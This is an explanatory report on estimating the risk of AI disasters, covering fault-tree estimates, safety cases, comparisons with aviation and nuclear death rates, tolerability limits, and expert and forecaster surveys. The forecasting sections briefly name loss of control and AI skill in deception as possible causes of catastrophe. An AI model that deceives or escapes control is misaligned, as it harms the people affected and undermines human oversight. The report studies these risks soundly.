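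| A fixed-rule check lets the advice through | 1 in 10 | Measured with planted errors |
| The operator approves it | 1 in 4 | Partly measured in a training simulator |
| Other lines cannot carry the extra power and shut down in turn | 1 in 20 | Calculated with a model of the network |
| Automatic disconnection of some customers fails to stop the spread | 1 in 10 | Mostly guessed, because large cascades are rare |
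| Emergency services and backup power do not keep deaths below 50 | 1 in 4 | Guessed from a few past blackouts |

Multiplying these six figures gives one such disaster in 32,000 years. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 15, giving a range from roughly one disaster in 2,000 years to one in 500,000 years.

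Dependence between the barriers could matter even more. If the same faulty sensor fed both the fixed-rule check and the operator's screen, neither the check nor the operator would catch the mistake, and the estimate would rise to one disaster in 800 years. Letting the model act without the operator's approval would make the disaster four times as likely, unless the operator could reverse the switching in time. If neighbouring utilities used the same model, they might have emergencies on the same afternoon and be unable to help each other.

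### Safety cases for learned components

A safety case combines such estimates with other evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that a delivery robot stops for pedestrians reliably enough on a particular campus. The evidence might be test results and field data, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. If the argument assumes that the campus has no snow, a reviewer can see that the case no longer holds in winter.

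In aviation or nuclear power, engineers can usually compare a system with a detailed specification, and the approved design stays fixed until someone formally changes it. A learned model has no such specification, and developers discover some of its abilities only after training. Lee and colleagues point out that an outside supplier may also update a model in ways the system's owner cannot control. Evidence gathered before the update would then describe a model no longer in use.

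A single average failure rate is weak evidence of safety because learned components can do much worse in some conditions than in others. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operating domain into situations, such as dry days and rainy nights, and estimating reliability separately for each. The component can first run in shadow mode, in which engineers record its outputs but the machine does not act on them. Each new result updates the estimate for the situation in which it probably occurred.

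Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 on dry days and one in 100 on rainy nights. In a city where 1% of encounters happen on rainy nights, it misses about one in 5,000 overall. In a city where 10% do, it misses about one in 900. Engineers could predict this higher rate from separate figures for each condition, but not from the first city's overall figure alone. Separate figures also let them restrict the machine's use at night and show which situations have hardly any data.

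The method still assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and someone has to choose the situations. Herd and colleagues tested it on single components and left combinations for later work, so it can't yet show how often a detector and its backup fail together.

### Adapting risk assessment to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary fault trees are not enough for general-purpose models. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers. A capable model may also pursue its goal in a way that no designer included in the tree, and further training can change its behaviour.

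Their alternative starts with a broad list of a model's capabilities and knowledge, and of what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace how each item could lead to harm, and also work backward from possible harms. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in wide bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

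Wide bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure that nobody can support, and critics can check the written assumptions. But the bands still depend heavily on judgement, and a report card could make weak estimates look firmer than they are, as the 1975 summary did. Properly testing the estimates would mean comparing them with later accident rates, which will take years.

### The scenario missing from the list

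All these methods can assess only the accidents that somebody thinks of. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that it could not prove its list was complete, but considered an omission unlikely to change the overall risk much. According to the NRC, analysts later found kinds of failure that the study had not fully recognised, including leaking pump seals and unexpected dependencies between systems. They also found new ways for operators to recover, so not every omission had made the estimate too low. Lists for AI systems are likely to have larger gaps, because there is less experience to draw on.

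*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection central. It argues that the biggest obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that nobody has thought of some of the relevant events, and that people tend to infer future disasters from past ones. Assigning a probability to every event on the list doesn't account for the events missing from it.

The proposed remedy is to make imagining disasters a regular job. One group would write detailed scenarios, including what caused each disaster and what might have limited it. Insurance underwriters would separately estimate each scenario's likelihood and cost, and the two groups would repeat the exercise. Keeping the groups separate stops the people who wrote a vivid scenario from also deciding how probable it is. A US government programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive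 car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

This would probably lengthen the list, and it could also make some frightening stories less convincing by forcing people to spell out every step. But underwriters have no claims history for an event that has never happened, so their probabilities may be little better than anyone else's. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

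Another remedy is to add barriers that work even when nobody has foreseen the cause. In the 1960s, General Electric proposed relaxing the requirements for containment buildings in return for more reliable emergency cooling. US regulators refused, and one of their advisers, Clifford Beck, defended independent barriers of different kinds, as Wellock recounts. A containment building can hold back radioactivity whether a valve, an operator or an unknown software fault caused the meltdown. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks likewise protected patients from a software fault.

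## Comparing the risk with aircraft, nuclear power and other technologies

People already live with cars, airliners, lifts and power stations, so the death rates of these technologies can help us judge whether an estimated risk from AI is high or low. But each industry measures exposure differently.

NHTSA (2026) estimates that US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, calculates a "fatality risk" for flying by counting each crash as the share of people on board who died. This averaged 0.12 per million flights from 2021 to 2025, so a passenger on a random flight had about a one in 8 million chance of dying.

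The EU had 750 accidental railway deaths in 2024, 2.1% of them passengers, according to *EU Railway Fatalities Drop* (2025). Kiprinform's *EU rail travel reached 8.7 billion trips and 444.5 billion passenger-kilometres* (2026) reports that passengers travelled 444.5 billion kilometres by train. The electricity figures come from Hannah Ritchie's *What Are the Safest and Cleanest Sources of Energy?* (2020), which takes its fossil-fuel rates from a peer-reviewed study by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007). The lift figure is the weakest. It is about 27 deaths a year, taken from an older US study by the Center for Construction Research and Training, divided by the industry's estimate of 18 billion trips.

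| Technology | Death rate | Deaths included |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving, US, 2025 | 1.10 per 100 million vehicle-miles | Everyone killed in traffic crashes |
| Scheduled airlines, worldwide, 2021–2025 | 0.12 per million flights | People on board |
| Trains, EU, 2024 | About 0.035 per billion passenger-km | Passengers |
| Lifts, US | About 1.5 per billion trips | Passengers and workers |
| Industrial robots, US, 2013–2017 | 7.7 per million robot-years | Workers |
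| Solar power | 0.02 per terawatt-hour | Accidents and air pollution |
| Nuclear power | 0.03 per terawatt-hour | As above, with Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Wind power | 0.04 per terawatt-hour | Accidents and air pollution |
| Hydropower | 1.3 per terawatt-hour | Accidents and air pollution |
| Gas | 2.8 per terawatt-hour | Accidents and air pollution |
| Coal | 24.6 per terawatt-hour | Accidents and air pollution |

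Pollution from plants that are working normally causes most deaths from coal and gas, so these rates are a poor measure of the risk from malfunctions. Lifts resemble industrial robots in that nearly half of the people they killed were working on or near them.

### Deaths per mile, per hour and per trip

We can compare forms of transport on the same measure, but their ranking depends on whether we count deaths per kilometre, per hour or per trip. The first column below gives EU deaths per billion passenger-kilometres in 2019, from the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics*. We calculated the other two columns by multiplying those rates by typical speeds and trip lengths, assuming flights of 1,500 km at 700 km/h, train trips of 51 km at 80 km/h, bus trips of 10 km at 25 km/h, and car and motorcycle trips of 15 km at 50 km/h.

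| Transport | Deaths per billion km | Per billion hours | Per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.08 | 56 | 120 |
| Train | 0.09 | 7 | 5 |
| Bus or coach | 0.24 | 6 | 2 |
| Car | 2.5 | 130 | 38 |
| Motorcycle | 36 | 1,800 | 550 |

Flying is the safest way to travel per kilometre, but a flight is about three times as dangerous as a car trip. Much of the danger comes during take-off and landing, which happen once per flight regardless of distance. Someone choosing between driving and flying to the same city should compare deaths per kilometre, while someone deciding whether to travel at all should look at deaths per trip. A robotaxi replaces a car on the same journey, so deaths per kilometre is a sensible measure. A household robot hardly travels, so its risk has to be measured per hour or per machine.

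The choice of whose deaths to include can matter even more. Collisions and derailments caused only 1.7% of EU railway deaths in 2022, according to the European Union Agency for Railways (2024). Most of the people killed on the railways that year were on the tracks without permission, and another 31% died in accidents at level crossings. Dividing all railway deaths in 2024 by the distance passengers travelled gives a rate almost 50 times the passenger rate in the first table.

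Death rates for American car travel have the same ambiguity. Gigafact (2025) gives a rate for 2022 that works out at 0.54 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, roughly half of NHTSA's recent figures. It is lower because it leaves out pedestrians and counts each mile driven with two people in the car as two passenger-miles. A robotaxi company that reported only its passengers' deaths would likewise leave out the risk to everyone else on the street.

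### What one in a billion means

People often cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as the standard that AI should meet. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, explains that the number dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They therefore set a limit for all the systems together of one severe accident per 10 million hours. It was impractical to check that hundreds of possible faults added up to less than this, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one per billion flight hours.

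The International Federation of Airworthiness compares the starting figure of one fatal accident per million flight hours with the risk of death over a human lifetime. Someone who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, so the chance of a fatal accident in an hour of flight would be close to that person's average chance of dying in any hour.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The FAA writes that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. These numbers cover only causes that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that wear out. Manufacturers rely largely on disciplined development and checking to deal with design errors in complex systems. A learned model's mistakes are closer to design errors, so aviation has no established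 way to calculate whether they meet the target.

Human driving in the US killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles in 2024. At 30 miles an hour, that distance takes about 3.3 million hours, so the rate is about 360 deaths per billion hours. This figure counts real deaths from every cause, including drunk drivers and bad weather, while the aviation target limits the calculated chance of a single kind of technical failure that could kill hundreds. The comparison therefore doesn't show that airliners are 360 times as safe as cars.

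Observed accidents give a fairer comparison. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). If flights average 2.5 hours, that is about 0.7 fatal accidents per 10 million hours, roughly a fifth of the rate for cars. But each accident kills far more people. An average of 198 people on board airliners died each year in that period, or about 23 per 10 million flight hours, which is six times the number cars kill per 10 million hours of driving. Flying is safer for each passenger only because airliners carry so many people.

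The Concorde budget of one severe accident from a technical fault per 10 million hours equals one per 300 million road miles at 30 miles an hour, only about 3.6 times stricter than the death rate with human drivers. Showing that a driverless fleet met this standard would take about 900 million miles without such an accident, or a little over four years at Waymo's present pace. Aviation's standard for a whole vehicle is much less demanding than "one in a billion" suggests, though it still allows only a tiny rate for each fault.

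### Rare accidents that kill many people

An average death rate doesn't show how many people die in each accident. Engineers show this with a societal risk curve, also called an F–N curve. For each number N on the horizontal axis, the curve gives F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve never rises as N increases, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. Both axes are normally logarithmic.

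The sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … equals the expected deaths a year, since an accident that kills five people adds to the first five terms. For the invented delivery robots in the first section, the curve is 10 at N = 1 and zero beyond it, while the plant controllers' curve stays at 0.01 up to N = 1,000. Both sums are 10, but only the plant controllers have accidents that kill many people at once.

The distribution of deaths per airline accident has a moderate tail. IATA reports that two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025. The fatality risk rose from 0.03 per million flights in 2023 to 0.17 in 2025, but there was no sign that the underlying danger of flying had grown sixfold. The number of seats limits the deaths on board, and the worst accident so far, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, killed 583 people.

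Dams have a much longer record. The Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975, and Ritchie estimates that about 171,000 people died in the flood and the famine and disease that followed, although other estimates are far lower. Hydropower's death rate is 1.3 per terawatt-hour, but it would be about 0.04 without that disaster. A rate calculated from a record without such a collapse would therefore have been about 30 times too low, even with perfect data.

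The risk of rare, severe accidents is harder to estimate for nuclear power, because most of the deaths that experts attribute to its accidents are indirect or delayed. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did. UN agencies projected that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Using that number would roughly double nuclear power's average death rate, but the rate would still be far below that of gas.

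Driverless fleets currently lie at the left of such a chart, with a few accidents that each killed one person. Human driving lies there too, but much higher. A faulty update could add an event with many deaths to the fleets' record, but whether it appears on the chart depends partly on how crashes are counted. If the update caused 40 fatal crashes in different streets, a crash database would list 40 small accidents, but a risk analyst should count one event with at least 40 deaths, since the crashes had a single cause.

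The fatality record of AI-run infrastructure would look more like that of the dams, with decades of no deaths followed by, for example, a blackout that kills hundreds. Nobody has enough data to draw either curve.

### How much risk is tolerable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out limits on the risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), based on earlier work on nuclear power stations. An individual risk above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

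American roads would narrowly fail the test for the public. About 36,600 people died on them in 2025, or one in every 9,300 residents. A technician who looked after 50 industrial robots, and was the only person they endangered, would have about a one in 2,600 chance of being killed each year. That is within the limit for workers, but high enough that the employer would have to justify the risk.

HSE also has a limit for societal risk, which it considers intolerable if a single industrial site is likely to have an accident that kills 50 or more people more than once in 5,000 years. The made-up electric utility in the previous section would meet this limit, with one such disaster in 32,000 years. If its barriers shared a faulty sensor, the estimate would be one in 800 years, and it would fail. Even if every utility met the limit, the risk to a whole country could be much higher. With 100 utilities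 that each had one such disaster in 32,000 years, the country would have one about every 320 years.

If a regulator applied the same limit to a robotaxi company that updates its whole fleet every month, each update could have at most a one in 60,000 chance of causing a disaster with 50 deaths, because there would be 60,000 updates in 5,000 years. No record of past updates could show that the risk was this low, so the company would have to rely on barriers, such as a separate braking system that updates cannot change.

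Discussing a survey of expert forecasts, MIT notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most risk frameworks. HSE's limit for an event that kills 50 people is one in 5,000 a year, or about 0.1% over five years, which is a hundred times lower. However, the survey also counted purely financial and political disasters, for which HSE has no limit.

The figures depend on judgements about how much risk society accepts. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to measure that level in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, private flying and electricity use with their monetary benefits. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those that others impose on them, and that the accepted risk rises roughly with the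 cube of the benefit.

Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. A deeper objection to Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly for their views on 30 activities and technologies. Respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high. They wanted stricter standards for imposed risks, and also for risks that were unfamiliar, dreaded or outside their control.

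Starr's factor of 1,000 is therefore a poor basis for regulation, but the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk still matters. A robotaxi passenger has chosen to take the risk, while a cyclist beside the car has not and gains little from the ride. AI also has most of the features that made Fischhoff's respondents stricter about risk, so the public may not accept a new machine merely because it kills no more people than an old one.

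### Should AI match a human or an airliner?

The argument for using human performance as the standard is that a machine slightly safer than people saves lives as soon as it replaces them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled this for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Requiring driverless cars to be as safe as airliners could keep drunk and tired people driving for many more years.

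That argument assumes that early accidents don't turn the public against the technology. Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a Chinese survey in which respondents would tolerate such cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. A regulator who approves a 10% improvement may save fewer lives than the model predicts if few people use the cars or one bad crash ends the programme.

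The other camp compares AI with aviation, where safety records vary widely by type of flying. US private and recreational flying had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, while major scheduled airlines had none. The private rate is about 20 times the rate for cars in this section's hourly comparison. Airlines are safer partly because of how their aircraft are built and operated, and Rabanser and colleagues want AI developers to borrow those practices as well as aviation's safety figures. They note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and that US nuclear regulators set mandatory response times for reactor computers. An AI agent that takes a different sequence of actions on each run would fail a requirement like the FAA's even if it rarely made a serious mistake.

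Considering what the machine replaces and how its failures spread resolves much of the disagreement. For accidents that happen one at a time, the human safety record is a reasonable minimum standard, as long as the comparison includes people outside the vehicle. That record is no guide to correlated failures, so a limit on societal risk is a better standard for those. Where AI would replace an airline crew or a chemical plant's protection system, the existing system is already so safe that matching it means meeting the stricter standard anyway.

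### How airlines became safer

Airliners have become safer over time. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
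| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The types of accident that these changes were meant to prevent became rarer. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aeroplane into the ground fell by 87% from the second generation to the third. Fatal losses of control in flight were 91% rarer in the fourth generation than in the third, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* records none for the fourth generation in the past decade. The electronic limits are fixed-rule software that can overrule a pilot, as MCAS could. Giving software this authority can therefore save lives when the design is sound.

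Airbus makes most of the fourth-generation aircraft in service, and its comparison somewhat favors them. The earlier generations flew with older air traffic control and training, so the aircraft account for only part of the fall from 2.45 to 0.04. Airbus also places the 737 MAX in the third generation because of its design, although it entered service in 2017. Airbus leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025 because investigators have not established the cause. Including that crash would add less than 0.01 to the fourth generation's rate.

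Institutions account for part of the improvement. In the 1970s the industry began to study how crews make mistakes, and by the 1980s airlines routinely taught junior pilots to challenge their captains and captains to listen. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots can report their own errors with some protection from punishment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, asks countries to investigate accidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame. It later promoted safety management systems, under which airlines must look for hazards before anyone is hurt.

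Differences between airlines suggest that this work matters. In 2025 IATA's members, which must pass a regular safety audit, had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Safer airlines may be more likely to join, so the audit may not explain the whole gap. African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights, six times the world average, though that rate is based on only seven accidents.

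Road safety has improved less steadily than airline safety. The US death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1975 to 1.11 in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, but was still 1.10 in 2025. Airlines, by contrast, went from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Phones and heavier vehicles probably kept the road death rate from falling further, but roads also lack aviation's way of learning from accidents, since police usually look for someone to blame and millions of drivers never hear what caused a crash.

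Driverless car companies could learn more from one another's crashes, as airlines do, but so far each learns mainly from its own. Competitors can read in federal reports what happened in a Waymo crash, but not in a Tesla crash.

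## What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

Safety records cover only machines already in use, so to judge the risk from future ones, researchers have asked experts, skilled forecasters and the public how likely a disaster is. The answers depend so much on what counts as a disaster that one person could sensibly give 80% under one definition and 1% under another.

### A disaster that kills 50 people

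In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks these groups' forecasts over three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

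The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute also asked when such an event would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

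Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Transport's low rank makes sense because a car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so a robotaxi fleet would probably need the same fault in many cars to kill 50. A power grid serves millions of people, though the danger there depends on what operators let AI do without approval.

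The 62% includes deliberate attacks and events that do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, so it is not the probability of a catastrophic malfunction. It also depends on what counts as AI. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more than 150 people, so if fixed-rule flight software counted as AI, the forecast event would already have happened twice by 2019.

### Converting 62% to a yearly chance

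Engineers usually work with yearly rates, so it helps to convert the panel's answer. Dividing 62% by the 24.5 years between the survey and the end of 2050 gives 2.5% a year, but this is too low. Some of the yearly risk goes into second and third disasters, which don't raise the chance of having at least one. If the yearly chance p is constant, the chance P of at least one event in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

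which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/n</sup>. For 62% over 24.5 years, p is about 3.9%, or one event every 25 years or so.

At that rate, the chance of an event by the end of 2035 would be 31%, the same figure the panel's answers imply (half of 62%). By the end of 2031, the chance would be about 20% at the constant rate and about 16% based on the panel's answers. The experts thus seem to expect the yearly danger to stay roughly level, even though AI will presumably control far more in the 2040s than it does now. They may think safeguards will improve as fast as use grows, or they may not have considered each decade separately.

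The panel's 31% is only a rough guide, because multiplying the medians from two separate questions may not give the median of the experts' combined estimates. Suppose one expert gives the event a 20% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 90% chance that it comes by 2035. A second gives 62% and 50%, and a third gives 90% and 20%. The medians are 62% and 50%, which multiply to 31%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 18%, 31% and 18%, so the median chance of an event by 2035 is 18%.

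A worldwide chance of 4% a year would not be extraordinary for heavy industry. If 200 industrial sites each just met the British regulator's limit of one accident with 50 deaths in 5,000 years, together they would have about a 4% chance of such an accident each year. Malfunctions account for only part of the 4% risk, and nobody knows how much. If they accounted for half, the chance of a qualifying malfunction by 2050 would be about 38%. That is more than half of 62% because an attack and a malfunction could both happen.

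### The Metaculus questions on malfunction

Two Metaculus questions deal more directly with fatal malfunctions. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a companion question requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. An event counts only if an AI system behaves unexpectedly. It does not count if a person ordered the AI to cause the disaster, or if the cause was human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

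The negligence rule could exclude many real accidents. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash, and NERC attributed the 2003 blackout to people and organisations rather than to the failed alarm program. A strict judge might therefore answer "no" after a disaster that most people would call an AI malfunction.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the lower threshold an 80% chance and the higher one 40%.

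| Forecasters | Event | Probability | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, experts | AI-driven, 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by end of 2050 | 3.9% |
| Panel, superforecasters | Same | 70% by end of 2050 | 4.8% |
| Panel, public | Same | 35% by end of 2050 | 1.7% |
| Metaculus, lower question | Malfunction, 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% by end of 2031 | 23% |
| Metaculus, higher question | Malfunction, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% by end of 2031 | 8% |

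Different financial thresholds explain much of the gap between the lower question and the panel. The lower question's threshold is $1 billion, which a trading error or a long computer outage could cost without hurting anyone, and the panel's is 100 times higher.

The Metaculus question with the higher threshold covers malfunctions that kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion in damage. Any such malfunction would also pass the panel's threshold, and the panel's event can be an attack as well, so the Metaculus event should be less likely. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave it a 40% chance by the end of 2031, while the experts' answers imply about 16% for the panel's broader event by 2031. Unless the panel has a much stricter rule for calling an event AI-driven, the two groups disagree.

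The panel probably deserves more weight here. Only 41 people had answered the higher Metaculus question, and people who choose to forecast AI disasters may well worry about them more than most. The question's median was 25% when 36 people had answered, so a few new or revised forecasts can move it a long way. The lower question had 141 forecasters, but they disagreed. At an earlier reading, its median was 75% and its mean only 64%, so some people gave far lower numbers.

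### The Delphi study

The MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

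Of the 24 risks, "lack of capability or robustness" is the closest to malfunction. It covers AI systems that fail to perform reliably when conditions vary, and 127 experts claimed expertise in it. It was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. The experts still gave it and every other risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Without extra precautions, they gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill in deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of such an outcome.

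One expert thought unreliable AI would most probably cause operational failures and bad decisions in areas such as healthcare and finance. The expert also thought catastrophe was possible if fragile AI components supported national infrastructure or defence systems that had no fallback.

In this study, the death threshold for "catastrophic" is more than a million, far higher than in the other forecasts. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, an accident that killed 50 people would be only "substantial", and one that killed 150 would be "severe". But experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so an infrastructure collapse across a continent counts as catastrophic however few people die. The study's example is several countries without power. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal comes close to this, although Spain officially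 confirmed only seven deaths. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The choice of experts may also have raised the percentages. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually concerned about AI, perhaps especially about the risks they work on. They chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

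The experts may also have defined AI differently. One cited the Boeing crashes as an example of AI already causing deaths, although MCAS was fixed-rule software.

The study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very high estimates can raise the mean well above the median. If nine experts answer 2% and a tenth answers 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is almost 11%.

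Combining the study's percentages would also be a mistake, since the catastrophes are probably correlated, as the researchers warn. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without extra precautions. Treating these as independent risks of exactly 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

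### Catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That threshold is around 800 million deaths, almost 5,000 times Ritchie's estimate of the death toll from the Banqiao dam collapse. No ordinary crash or blackout could plausibly kill so many people, so these forecasts presumably reflect other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, war or loss of control.

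The Forecasting Research Institute asked for this probability under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also includes the experts' answers without either assumption and forecasts from four AI models.

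| Forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times as high, mainly because society would have less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. These ratios apply only to global catastrophes, not to smaller accidents such as a factory robot crushing a technician.

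The four AI models' median forecast for 2050 is three times the experts' figure, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. These do not count as four independent forecasts, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strong correlations between the forecasting errors of models from different companies.

Some people who work on AI give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). That is more than 1% a year, compared with about 0.08% a year for the panel's estimate of 2% by 2050, which covers a less extreme outcome.

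### How accurate are forecasts of rare events?

The usual way to test forecasters is to agree on a precise question and a deadline, then wait for the outcome. Harford points out that this is not a satisfactory test for a forecast of human extinction. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, and we may also learn something from them about larger disasters.

Two Metaculus questions about AI disasters, both with a deadline at the end of 2024, resolved as "no". *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) concerned a disaster that people would widely blame on a cyberattack using AI, and forecasters gave it a 1% chance. They gave about a 0% chance to *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some important way occur* (Metaculus, 2023).

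Two correct answers are almost no evidence of accuracy. If the two events were independent and each had a 50% chance of happening, there would still have been a 25% chance that neither happened. By the 3/N rule, about 300 independent questions of this kind would all have to resolve as "no" to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than 1% of the time.

Better evidence comes from more ordinary questions, on which superforecasters have a strong record. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on less common ones, such as conditional forecasts. The panel's answers about the slow and rapid scenarios are conditional forecasts. At most one scenario can come true, so nobody can ever score both sets of answers.

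Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. On the 50-death question, however, superforecasters give the higher probability, 70% compared with the experts' 62%, so alarm among people who work on AI is not the only reason that figure is high.

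Experts have recently been too cautious about what AI can do. In the survey by Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Understanding AI, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of these famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The proof was found with the company's AI. If the yearly chance had been constant, 60% by 2040 would have meant about a 6% chance in the first year. One surprise doesn't prove that the experts are biased. It also doesn't show whether they overestimate or underestimate accidents, since more capable AI could bring both riskier uses and better safeguards.

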